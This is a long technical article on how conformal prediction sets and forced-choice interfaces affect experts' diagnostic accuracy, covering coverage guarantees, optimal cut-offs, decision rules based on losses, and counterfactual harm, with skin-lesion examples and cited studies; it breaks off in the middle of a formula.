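# How Model-Generated Answer Sets Change Expert Decisions

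## How answer sets are built and shown

An answer set is a short list of possible answers that a machine-learning model selects to help a person decide a case. More common decision aids offer a single answer, often with a confidence figure. Answer sets are used mostly in classification tasks, where each case has one correct label from a fixed list, such as the disease in a scan, the animal in a photograph, or the code for a line in a medical record. Doctors already use a similar list, called a differential diagnosis, of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. How a set can affect a decision depends largely on the rule for choosing which answers to include and on whether the person may give an answer outside the set.

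### One lesion, three screens

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a telehealth doctor who judges photographs of skin conditions. Suppose a patient uploads a picture of a dark, uneven patch. An image model trained on seven diagnoses computes a probability for each, and the highest is 34%, for an ordinary mole.

The simplest screen shows one diagnosis for a patch of skin, such as "mole, 34%", and the doctor accepts or overrules it. Another screen shows three diagnoses, mole, melanoma and benign keratosis (a harmless, wart-like growth), with a button marked "Other" that opens the remaining four. This is an open interface, which displays the set but also accepts answers from outside it. Without the button, it would be a forced-choice interface, which accepts only the three. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal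 Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the forced-choice design, and *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) later compared it with the open design, calling them "strict" and "lenient". If the patch is really a basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that the model put at 4%, a good doctor can still get it right by overruling the single answer or using the "Other" button, but even a good doctor can't with the forced-choice interface, because it doesn't accept that diagnosis.

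An answer set shows clinicians the plausible diagnoses that a single answer would leave out, which here include melanoma. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a test of large pretrained models on cancer data, describes a breast-cancer case in which the set held the label "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in their level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. A clinician who sees those three labels together has a reason to order another HER2 test before deciding on treatment. Across four tasks in the same work, the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's single best answer was wrong. This figure slightly overstates the benefit, since a longer set is more likely to include the correct label just because it is longer. In about one in five of those cases, the set did not contain the correct label either.

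A bare set doesn't show the doctor which diagnosis is more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that, without this information, anyone who wants the lowest average loss has no defined best way to use the set. They report a clear rule for a very cautious person, which is to treat every diagnosis in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set includes melanoma, that probably means a biopsy.

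### From past cases to a cut-off

Melanoma at 30% made the list and basal cell carcinoma at 4% did not, so the cut-off lies somewhere between those two probabilities. The probabilities that a neural network outputs often fail to match real frequencies, so if a designer simply picked a round number such as 10%, nobody would know how many correct answers it excluded. Conformal prediction instead derives the cut-off from the model's record on past cases. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) recounts that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. An answer set produced by a statistical rule like this is called a prediction set.

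*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard method for building answer sets, which requires a trained model and *n* past cases with known answers that were not used to train it.

1. Score each past case as *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct answer. A score near 0 means the model put almost all its weight on the right answer, and a score near 1 means it was badly wrong.
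2. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This adjusted quantile is the cut-off *q*.
3. For a new case, compute 1 − *p* for every possible answer and admit each answer whose score is at or below *q*. That is the same as admitting every answer with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

(Straitouri and colleagues admit only scores strictly below the cut-off, which makes a difference only when a score lands exactly on it.)

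Suppose the model gave the correct diagnoses of nine past lesions probabilities of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 25 and 10%. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.75, is the cut-off, so a diagnosis enters the set if its probability is at least 25%. For a target of 90%, the position is 9 and the ninth score, 0.90, is the cut-off, so a probability of 10% is enough.

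| New lesion | Model's probabilities | Set at 80% target | Set at 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mole 88%, six others at 5% or less | Mole | Mole |
| B | Mole 34%, melanoma 30%, benign keratosis 27%, four others at 4% or less | Mole, melanoma, benign keratosis | The same three |
| C | 22, 20, 18, 15, 12, 8 and 5% | Empty | The five most probable |

Nine cases are too few for a target of 95%. The position would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the procedure includes all seven diagnoses in every answer set.

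The formula has a "+ 1" because the new lesion's score for its correct diagnosis is ranked along with the nine old scores. Nobody knows that score yet, but if the new lesion is the same sort of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the score is at or below the cut-off, so the correct diagnosis is in the set.

Lesion A's set is a singleton, a set with one member. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reading of set sizes, in which several labels mean uncertainty, a singleton means confidence, and an empty set means the case is too unusual for any class. But an empty set may not be a reliable sign of an unusual case. Lesion C's set is empty because the model spread its probability thinly, which could also happen with a blurry photo of an ordinary mole, while a photo of a carpet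 might well be scored as 88% mole. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the blogger Jessica describes a related and common misreading, in which people take the score as a measure of how strange a case is in itself, when it concerns the fit between a case and a label. Lesion C's set also goes from the shortest to the longest when the target moves from 80% to 90%, which makes it hard to read set size as confidence.

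Other scores avoid the problem. In the method that Angelopoulos and Bates call adaptive prediction sets, a past case's score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely answer down to and including the correct one. The method then adds answers to a new case's set in the same order until their total probability passes the cut-off. With an invented cut-off of 0.85, lesion A gets one diagnosis, B gets three and C gets five. The simpler score produces the smallest sets on average, but it tends to miss the correct answer too often in hard groups of cases and too rarely in easy ones.

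Answer sets can be quite short in practice. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* reports that most skin-lesion test images received one or two labels when the coverage target was 80%.

### What coverage promises

Coverage is the share of cases in which the answer set contains the correct answer. For a set *C*(*X*) and a correct answer *Y*, conformal prediction guarantees

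1 − α ≤ P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two scores tie. The lower limit holds for any model, including a terrible one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that a poor model pays in size instead, with large sets. In the extreme case where the scores are pure noise, the set is a random handful of labels, just big enough to hit the target. So high coverage alone is no recommendation. A system that lists all seven diagnoses for every patient has 100% coverage and is useless.

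The guarantee is also an average over many lesions, so it doesn't mean that the set for lesion B has an 80% chance of containing the correct answer. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, an error that could matter to a patient. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which one group makes up 90% of people and another makes up 10%. Sets that always contain the correct answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one still meet a 90% guarantee.

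A method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual only with further assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues derive from classical testing theory that a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce trivially large sets. Weaker versions use a separate cut-off for each group or each diagnosis, but each cut-off needs its own past cases. The ordinary version can fall short where errors are most dangerous, as it did for melanoma in one dataset examined in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025).

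The guarantee also averages over the past cases used to set the cut-off. A different nine lesions would have given a different cut-off and a different long-run coverage. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation, coverage in the nine-lesion example has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around its 80% mean. With 1,000 past cases and a target of 90%, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why they suggest using about 1,000 cases.

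All of this assumes that new cases resemble the past ones. The technical condition, called exchangeability, is that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A hospital breaks this condition when it buys a different camera or uses a model calibrated at another clinic. A change in the mix of diseases also breaks it, and is easier to overlook. Suppose a general practice calibrates the model on patients who mostly have moles, which the model recognises easily, and a cancer centre then adopts the same cut-off. Coverage drops because hard cases are common there, even if each disease looks the same as before. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of past cases in such a situation, or reweighting the old set if the new mix is known.

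### Top-k lists and lists from language models

A top-k list contains the *k* answers the model ranks highest, with the same *k* for every case. With *k* = 3, lesion A's list has the mole plus two diagnoses to which the model assigns very low probability, while the probabilities of the three diagnoses on lesion C's list add up to only 60%. Often *k* is the number of answers that fit on the screen, and the list then has no coverage guarantee.

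A fixed-length list of the model's top *k* answers can also be built to meet a coverage target. If each past case is scored by the rank of its correct answer, the conformal method returns a single *k* for all cases that meets the target. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compares fixed-length lists with variable-length conformal sets at equal coverage. The two formats then differ in that the conformal sets are shorter on average and their length carries information about the case.

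Under the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance, decision software for clinicians could avoid regulation as a medical device only if it gave several options, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Critics complained that this made developers invent choices where clinical guidelines supported only one. The agency has since revised the guidance and intends not to enforce its device requirements for tools that give a single output.

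A chatbot asked for the five most likely diagnoses will return five, but it doesn't select them using a cut-off set from past cases. How often its lists include the correct diagnosis is therefore unknown until someone measures it.

Conformal prediction can still work when the options are fixed in advance. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies it to multiple-choice clinical questions by sampling a language model's answer to each question many times and building the set from the sampled answers. The target coverage was 90%. On diagnosis questions, LLaMA-3.1-70B reached 85.16% coverage with an average of 1.09 options per set, so nearly all of its sets contained a single answer. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 95.34% with an average of 1.19. The coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results because the diagnosis questions are a subgroup of a larger test.

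High coverage is harder to guarantee for free text than for a fixed list of answers. With seven fixed diagnoses, a designer can always reach 100% coverage by listing all seven. Nobody can list every sentence a language model might write, so the answer set has to come from a finite number of samples. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) starts from the fact that those samples may contain no correct answer. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the resulting limit on coverage the "matchability ceiling". If twenty sampled diagnoses include the right one for only 85% of patients, no cut-off applied to those samples can bring coverage above 85%.

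### What the forced-choice interface changes

Straitouri and colleagues removed the "Other" button because, with it, accuracy depends on whether the expert learns to judge when to leave the set, and earlier research on decision aids made them doubt that experts would. Without the button, the designer controls a trade-off through α. A smaller α produces sets that omit the correct answer less often, but they are longer and harder to choose from. The researchers compare the restriction to the automatic systems that keep pilots from certain actions, and add that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. That exception is a bigger concession than it looks, because it lets a doctor choose an answer outside the set, as the "Other" button did, though less easily.

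The drawback of answer sets is that the model can leave out the correct answer. With an open interface, where the doctor can choose an answer outside the set, the omission is misleading but the doctor may still recover. Under forced choice, the doctor must pick from the set and is certain to be wrong. Some of these errors occur in cases that the doctor would have got right alone, which is known as counterfactual harm.

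Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez make an exception for empty sets, which can't contain the correct answer, and let the expert choose from all labels. Accuracy under their forced-choice interface therefore can't exceed coverage plus the share of empty sets. As the allowed error rate becomes very high, the sets shrink until many are empty, so the expert decides more and more cases unaided.

A singleton is a set with only one answer. A doctor who sees only "mole", and can enter only "mole", has nothing to decide, so the model has automated the diagnosis even though the doctor clicks on it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez leave singletons out when they plot success against set size for sets that contain the correct answer, because success on them is always 100%.

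Coverage doesn't control how often a system automates a case under forced choice, or how often those automated answers are right. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, and a coverage target of 90%, which two very different systems could meet. The first returns only the correct answer in 80% of cases, only the wrong answer in 10% and both answers in 10%. With forced choice, it automates 90% of cases and gets one in nine of those wrong. The second returns both answers in 90% of cases and only the wrong answer in the other 10%, so it automates just 10% of cases and gets all of them wrong.

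Straitouri and colleagues also note that for some models and some data, the sets that help the expert most contain either a single label or every label. The aid then only divides the cases between the model and the expert, which computer scientists call algorithmic triage.

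## Theory of when a restricted choice raises accuracy

Forcing an expert to choose from a set helps in some cases but guarantees an error when the set omits the correct answer. Whether accuracy rises overall depends on how often the set contains the correct answer and how well the expert chooses when it does.

### The break-even point

Leaving aside empty sets, every correct decision under forced choice comes from a case that the set covers:

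accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the correct answer is in the set.

With *Ŷ* for the person's choice, this is P(*Ŷ* = *Y*) = P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) × P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)).

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 760 of 1,000 cases correctly. If the doctor must instead choose from a model's sets, and these contain the correct diagnosis in 950 cases, the doctor will get the other 50 wrong. The restriction therefore raises accuracy only if the doctor chooses correctly in more than 80% of those 950 cases (760/950). At 88%, the doctor would get 836 right.

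How hard it is to pass 80% depends on which 50 cases the model gets wrong. If the doctor alone would have failed on all 50, all 760 unaided successes are among the 950 covered cases. The doctor is already 80% accurate on those, so even slight help from the sets raises overall accuracy. If the 50 are no harder for the doctor than the rest, the doctor alone would have got 38 of them right, along with 722 of the 950, which is 76%. The sets then have to raise accuracy on the covered cases by four percentage points to offset the 38 correct answers lost.

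Much of the gain may also come from the model alone. Suppose 500 of the 950 covered cases have singleton sets, so the only answer offered is the correct one. The doctor then needs to get 260 of the remaining 450 right (58%) to break even, and 336 (75%) to reach 836.

Complementarity also requires the doctor and model together to be more accurate than the model alone. If the model's top diagnosis is right in 800 cases, the doctor must be right in more than 84% of the covered cases to meet this requirement, so 88% is enough.

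### Why there can be a best set size

Adding answers to a set never lowers its coverage, but it may make the correct answer harder to pick. The monotonicity assumption holds that if two sets both contain the correct answer, a person does at least as well with the smaller set as with the larger one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez stated this assumption in two forms, which differ in what an experiment could check.

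Researchers can test the prediction about average accuracy by randomly assigning doctors to see either a short set of diagnoses for a case or a longer set that includes all of the short one, with the correct diagnosis in both. The share of doctors who get the case right should be at least as high with the short set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment with people supported this prediction except on very easy images.

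Under the untestable form, any doctor who gets a case right with the longer set would also have got it right with the shorter one, with everything else held fixed. No experiment can confirm this, because a doctor can't see the same case for the first time twice. This form implies the average form, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors are right with three options and 70 of a comparable 100 are right with two. The shorter set may have helped ten doctors and hurt nobody, or helped twenty and hurt ten, and the data would be the same. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) advises caution about relying on the untestable form in high-stakes work because the difference between the two forms affects estimates of harm.

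The invented example can be extended to lists of different lengths, with ten possible diagnoses:

| Diagnoses on the list | Cases covered | Accuracy on covered cases | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 100% | 800 |
| 2 | 900 | 94% | 846 |
| 3 | 950 | 88% | 836 |
| 5 | 980 | 82% | 804 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 76% | 760 |

When a list grows from two diagnoses to three, it includes the correct diagnosis in 50 more cases, and the doctor gets 44 of them right. But the third option also lowers the doctor's accuracy from 94% to 88% on the 900 cases where the shorter list already included the correct diagnosis. The doctor gets 54 fewer of those cases right, so the longer list results in ten fewer correct answers overall.

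When doctors must choose from the list, their accuracy equals the model's if the list has one diagnosis, and equals their own unaided accuracy if it has all ten. A designer who knew the whole table could therefore always pick a length at least as good as either alone. Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the best length is between one and ten, though. A single diagnosis may be best if the model is nearly perfect, and the full list may be best if the model is useless. Conformal sets vary in length from case to case, but the designer faces the same trade-off when choosing the error rate α.

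### Searching for the best cut-off

Experts' accuracy at each set size is unknown until they use the system, and testing every cut-off on real experts would be expensive. Straitouri and colleagues instead estimated that accuracy from how the experts perform without aid.

Their starting point is the expert's confusion matrix, which records how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Suppose that when the truth is melanoma, a dermatologist working alone answers melanoma 70% of the time, mole 20%, benign keratosis 6% and something else 4%. The researchers assume that removing options leaves the relative appeal of the others unchanged, an assumption behind a standard model of choice called the multinomial logit. If *c*(*y*, *y′*) is the share of cases with true label *y* in which the expert answers *y′*, the chance of success with a set *C* that contains *y* is

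*c*(*y*, *y*) / Σ *c*(*y*, *y′*), summed over every *y′* in *C*.

When the options are melanoma, mole and keratosis, the dermatologist correctly chooses melanoma with probability 70/96, or 73%. Removing keratosis raises this only to 70/90 (78%), while removing mole raises it to 70/76 (92%). In this model, removing wrong options never lowers the probability of a correct choice, because it only shrinks the denominator. The average form of monotonicity therefore holds by construction.

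The search for a cut-off then takes four steps.

1. List the candidates. With *m* past cases for calibration there are only *m* possible cut-offs, because each one is the score of a past case.
2. For each cut-off, build the sets for a further group of cases with known answers.
3. Give each case its estimated chance of success from the formula, or zero if the set excludes the correct answer, and average over the cases.
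4. Keep the cut-off with the highest average.

A standard inequality bounds the sampling error. With 1,200 cases and 95% confidence, each estimate is within about 6.5 percentage points of its true value, so the chosen cut-off is at most 13 points worse than the best one. This guarantee is loose, but in simulation the chosen cut-offs came very close to the best. The bound also depends on the choice model being correct. It does not use conformal coverage and would hold for any family of sets indexed by a cut-off.

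Here is the simulated accuracy, in percent, on artificial tasks with ten labels:

| Expert alone | With a 30% accurate model | With a 50% accurate model | With a 70% accurate model | With a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41 | 58 | 75 | 91 |
| 50 | 55 | 68 | 80 | 93 |
| 70 | 72 | 79 | 87 | 95 |
| 90 | 90 | 91 | 95 | 98 |

The gains were largest when the expert and the model were about equally accurate. An expert and a model that were each 50% accurate reached 68% together, while a 90% accurate expert gained nothing from a 30% accurate model. As α rose from zero, accuracy climbed to a peak and then fell, as the trade-off predicts. Better experts did best with longer sets, because they lose less accuracy from extra options and more when the correct label is excluded. The average relative gain grew with the number of labels, from 48% with ten labels to 69% with a hundred.

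Straitouri and colleagues then used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 photographs in ten classes, each with labels from about 50 people. The average person was right 94.7% of the time, and three image models scored between 92.8% and 96.4%. The simulated expert reached 98.7% to 99.0% accuracy with sets from these models, compared with 96.7% to 98.0% with the best top-*k* lists.

No person used the system in either experiment, and the simulated expert probably complements the model better than a real person would. Its chance of confusing two labels depends on the true label but not on how hard the particular image is. Its errors therefore aren't concentrated on images that are also hard for the model, such as blurry photographs, as a real person's would be. A version with levels of difficulty was also tried, but the main results come from the simpler one.

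#### Why the expert need not judge the model

Experts who must choose from the model's answer set don't have to decide, case by case, when to trust the model. Instead, the designer can measure beforehand how often the sets contain the correct label and estimate how well experts choose within them. If every restriction would lower accuracy, the designer can offer all the labels, and the expert will be no less accurate than without the model.

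This requires the designer to know how experts choose. It also protects only the experts' average accuracy. Suppose a hospital sets its cut-off using the confusion matrix of its whole staff, and the resulting coverage is 90%. A specialist who is right 95% of the time alone can't exceed 90% with the system, even if colleagues become more accurate.

The choice model is open to question because it assumes that the remaining options keep their relative appeal when others are removed. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails in many experiments on consumer choice. Straitouri and colleagues tested what would happen if it failed badly. In the most extreme case, experts who would have chosen a removed wrong answer always choose one of the remaining wrong answers instead. A dermatologist who is right 70% of the time alone would then still be right 70% of the time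 when choosing between "melanoma" and "mole", because the 10% of cases in which they would have chosen a removed diagnosis would all become "mole".

Sets with two or more answers give no help under that assumption, yet the simulated expert on CIFAR-10H still improved because many sets were singletons containing the correct label. All of the improvement in that version came from these cases, which the model had in effect automated. Anyone who reports a gain from forced choice should therefore say how much of it remains once singletons are removed.

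Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later dropped the choice model and learned the best cut-off from people's live decisions. Other researchers have applied the principle in new settings. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) has several experts choose from the same set, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) restricts the moves open to a player in a wildfire game. The method for the game is designed to meet the same minimum standard, an average result no worse than the human's or the AI agent's alone.

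### When the most accurate set is not conformal

Tuning the cut-off finds the best conformal sets, but other sets may lead to higher accuracy. A conformal set built from the usual scores always consists of the model's top-ranked answers down to some point in the ranking, without skipping any. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example with three labels where being unable to skip an answer lowers the expert's accuracy.

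The three labels, A, B and C, have true probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the true label is A, the expert can't recognise it and guesses evenly among the labels on offer. When the true label is B or C, the expert chooses it 60% of the time and A the other 40%, so the expert never confuses B with C.

| Set | Coverage | Accuracy on covered cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 40% |
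| A, B | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| B, C | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The best set leaves out A, the most probable answer. No conformal predictor that follows the model's ranking can produce this set, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The set has much lower coverage than the full list, so a designer who ranked sets by coverage would reject it. The expert will also get every case of A wrong, which would be hard to defend if A were the dangerous disease.

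De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most accurate set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it efficiently for every input unless P = NP. The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding *k* points in a network that are all joined to one another by lines (a clique). It treats each point as an equally likely label and assumes an expert who never confuses two labels joined by a line. If *k* labels form a clique, the expert makes no mistakes among them, so the set's accuracy is *k* divided by the total number of labels. Deciding whether some set is that accurate therefore amounts to deciding whether the clique exists.

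Showing only the most probable of *L* labels always achieves at least 1/*L* of the best possible accuracy. De Toni and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee substantially better for every input unless P = NP. These worst-case results matter when there are too many labels for a computer to try every set, as with thousands of medical codes. The seven skin diagnoses form only 127 non-empty sets, so a computer can try them all.

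For longer lists they propose a greedy method. For each *k*, it takes the model's top *k* labels, starts from an empty set, and adds one label at a time, choosing whichever gives the highest estimated accuracy. It keeps the best set found across all rounds. Each round ends with all of the top *k* labels in the set, which is a set that a conformal predictor could have produced. The method therefore evaluates every conformal option, and its final set can't have lower estimated accuracy than any of them.

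That guarantee holds only if the conformal scores rank labels in the same order as the model's probabilities. It also applies only to estimated accuracy, which the method calculates from the model's probabilities and the expert's confusion matrix. If the probabilities or the matrix are inaccurate, real accuracy could be lower. The greedy method can also miss the best set. In the three-label example, it always adds A first, because A alone scores 40%, and ends with the full list at 49%, so it never tries the set containing only B and C.

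The greedy method did much better in simulation, where it matched a brute-force search. In one artificial task with a 70% accurate model and an expert who was right 38% of the time alone, conformal sets raised the expert's accuracy to at most 73%, and greedy sets raised it to 78%. The margin was smaller on distorted photographs in 16 classes. At the highest distortion, the simulated expert's accuracy rose from 60.3% alone to 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the greedy sets. At the lowest distortion, the two methods tied. The greedy method had the advantage of using the exact choice model behind the simulated expert, but the conformal sets also had an advantage, because they used whichever α did best on the test cases.

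For the labels examined, the greedy sets contained both the correct label and the one the expert most often confuses with it only a third to a half as often as the conformal sets did. In the melanoma example, a greedy set would leave out "mole" and keep "keratosis". This is why the greedy sets succeeded even though they were larger overall than the conformal sets.

### The objection from decision theory

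All of this theory measures performance by the share of correct answers, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a missed keratosis. Straitouri and colleagues leave other kinds of loss to future work. Hullman and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because coverage has no clear connection to what a decision maker wants or knows.

They illustrate this with three conditions, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose a system with 95% coverage returns the set {B, C}. One doctor might assume a 95% chance that this particular set contains the true condition and divide it in proportion to the priors, which gives B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. Another might ignore the priors and treat B and C as equally likely. A third might recall how often each condition turned out to be true when this same set appeared, which could make any of the three the most likely. If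 C is worth treating only when its probability is above 40%, the first doctor withholds the treatment and the second gives it.

A calibrated probability is easier to use, since the doctor can weight how bad each action would be under each condition by the probability of that condition, then choose the action that is least bad on average. This works only if the doctor knows nothing that the model doesn't. Suppose the patient mentions that the lesion bled last week. The model's probability is right, on average, for photographs like this one, but it may be badly wrong for patients whose lesions look like this and bleed. Hullman and colleagues point out that organisations often keep an expert involved because they expect the expert to have such information. However, a doctor who already knew exactly how images relate to diseases would gain nothing from the set.

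This objection applies only partly to forced choice, because the designer needs to know how experts choose from a set, not how they ought to use it. Hullman and colleagues cite this search for the most effective coverage level as an example of the work they want to see. The confusion matrix also reflects the expert's private knowledge, at least on average, because that knowledge shapes the expert's answers. In an individual case, however, the restriction can prevent the expert from using that knowledge, since the bleeding may point to a diagnosis that the set excludes.

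In an earlier exchange, the computer scientist Ben Recht argued that a doctor who can correct a bad decision later has little need for accurate sets. Jessica replies in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* that a set might still remind a hurried doctor of an overlooked condition, or distract them with irrelevant ones. She leaves open whether sets with a coverage guarantee would lead to better decisions than a plain top-*k* list.

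### Decision rules from a stated loss

Work published in 2026 meets the objection about goals by starting from the costs. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, assume a table of losses, one for each combination of action and true condition, and ask which action keeps the expected loss lowest in the worst case that coverage allows. If a set is wrong with probability at most α, the worst case for an action puts probability 1 − α on the costliest condition inside the set and α on the costliest one outside, if that is costlier still. The action's score is therefore

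worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the term after the plus sign counts as zero if it is negative. The rule is to take the action with the lowest score.

One of their experiments uses chest X-rays with four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. In the high-stakes version, doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 costs 100. Applying the formula to a set that contains only "normal" gives these scores:

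| Action | Worst loss if "normal" is right | Worst loss if it is wrong | Score at α = 5% | Score at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 70 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 70 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| More tests | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The rule recommends sending the patient home at 95% coverage and ordering more tests at 90%. The worst-case rule for cautious people, which Kiyani and colleagues analysed in 2025, uses only the outcomes in the set and would recommend sending the patient home at any α. It is the right rule for someone who cares only about the outcomes in the best 1 − α share of cases, but someone who minimises expected loss also has to consider the remaining cases.

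Wang and Dobriban also derive the sets from the losses. Their method picks a provisional action for each patient and includes the conditions for which that action's loss would stay within a set limit. It varies coverage between patients, allocating more where this reduces loss most, and then uses a conformal step to guarantee the average coverage. The resulting set is more like a list of conditions for which the planned treatment would be acceptable than a differential diagnosis.

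With the original, milder losses, this method made fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for a patient with a given disease) than the one by Kiyani and colleagues, but its average loss was slightly higher. With the tenfold penalties, it almost eliminated critical mistakes. Simply acting on the model's recalibrated probabilities gave the lowest average loss under the milder losses, but with many more critical mistakes. It also had the lowest average loss under the tenfold penalties, though only marginally, so the reason to use sets in this experiment is that they protect against critical mistakes.

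The theory also assumes coverage of 1 − α for each kind of patient, while the experiments used sets with only average coverage.

Probabilities are a worse guide to decisions when they drift away from reality. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) gives the example of a storm barrier that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent. A forecast of 15% justifies putting it up, but if the true chance is 5%, the barrier is not worth the cost, so a fairly small forecasting error reverses the decision. The paper's method adjusts the sets after each outcome and takes the losses into account. On four prediction problems that unfold over time, including one on spikes in electricity prices, it had a lower average loss than acting on the probabilities directly. Whether probabilities or sets are the better choice therefore seems to depend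 on how reliable the probabilities are.

Treatment decisions are more complicated because the outcome depends on the action. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action its own set of likely outcomes and show that 90% coverage for each action does not guarantee 90% coverage for the action chosen. For example, the sets for two treatments might each miss the true outcome for 10% of patients, but never for the same patients. A set that wrongly omits a bad outcome makes its treatment look safer, so a cautious rule will tend to pick that treatment. In the worst case, the chosen treatment's set is wrong for 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin therefore build sets that meet the coverage requirement for whichever action the rule selects.

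Once someone has written the loss table, these methods use an algorithm, not a doctor, to choose an action based on the table and the set. The algorithm doesn't take into account the patient's remark about bleeding. A doctor could use that remark to overrule the recommended action, but the guarantee would then no longer apply to the decision, and the result would again depend on whether the doctor knows when to overrule.

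## Theory of the harm done by excluded answers

In the running example, forced choice raised the doctor's correct diagnoses from 760 in 1,000 to 836. The sets omit the correct diagnosis in 50 cases, and the doctor gets all of them wrong. Suppose these cases are a little harder than average, and the doctor alone would have got 30 of them right. Forced choice then loses those 30 correct diagnoses. In the 950 covered cases, it raises the number of correct diagnoses from 730 to 836, a gain of 106. A hospital that compared only the totals would see the net gain of 76 and miss the loss of 30.

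The 30 patients who lose a correct diagnosis are different people from the 106 who gain one, and average accuracy doesn't show how many there are of each. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the same point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of the people the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. *Counterfactual harm* proves that the difference in average outcome between two options always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, just as the net gain of 76 correct diagnoses equals 106 minus 30.

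### Defining the harm

In their 2024 work on harm, Straitouri and colleagues start from an answer that an expert gave alone and ask what the same expert would have answered with the set. The harm in one case is the expected value of

max{0, 1[right alone] − 1[right with the set]},

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the expert was wrong alone, the harm is zero, because the set can't make a wrong answer worse. If the expert was right alone, the harm is the probability that the expert would have been wrong with the set. Averaged over all cases, this gives *H*, the share of cases that a person would get right alone and wrong with the aid.

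The definition by Richens and colleagues compares what happened after an action with what would have happened under a default action, which here is letting the expert answer alone. Straitouri and colleagues object that to collect answers given with the system, a hospital would have to use it and perhaps harm patients. Their own definition reverses the comparison, so it needs only answers that experts gave without the system. The two definitions can assign different harm to an individual case, but their averages over all cases are the same, because both count the cases the expert would get right alone and wrong with the set.

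*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) use the same term slightly differently. In both papers, the human first proposes a set of answers, and harm means that the model drops a correct answer from that set.

### What a trial can reveal

The definition compares the answers a doctor would give to the same case with and without the set, but nobody observes both. Even a randomised trial could show that doctors are right in 76% of cases alone and 83.6% with the sets, but not how many cases they would get right both ways.

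Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the most that such a trial can establish. If *p*₀ is the success rate alone and *p*₁ the success rate with the aid, then

max{0, *p*₀ − *p*₁} ≤ *H* ≤ min{*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁}.

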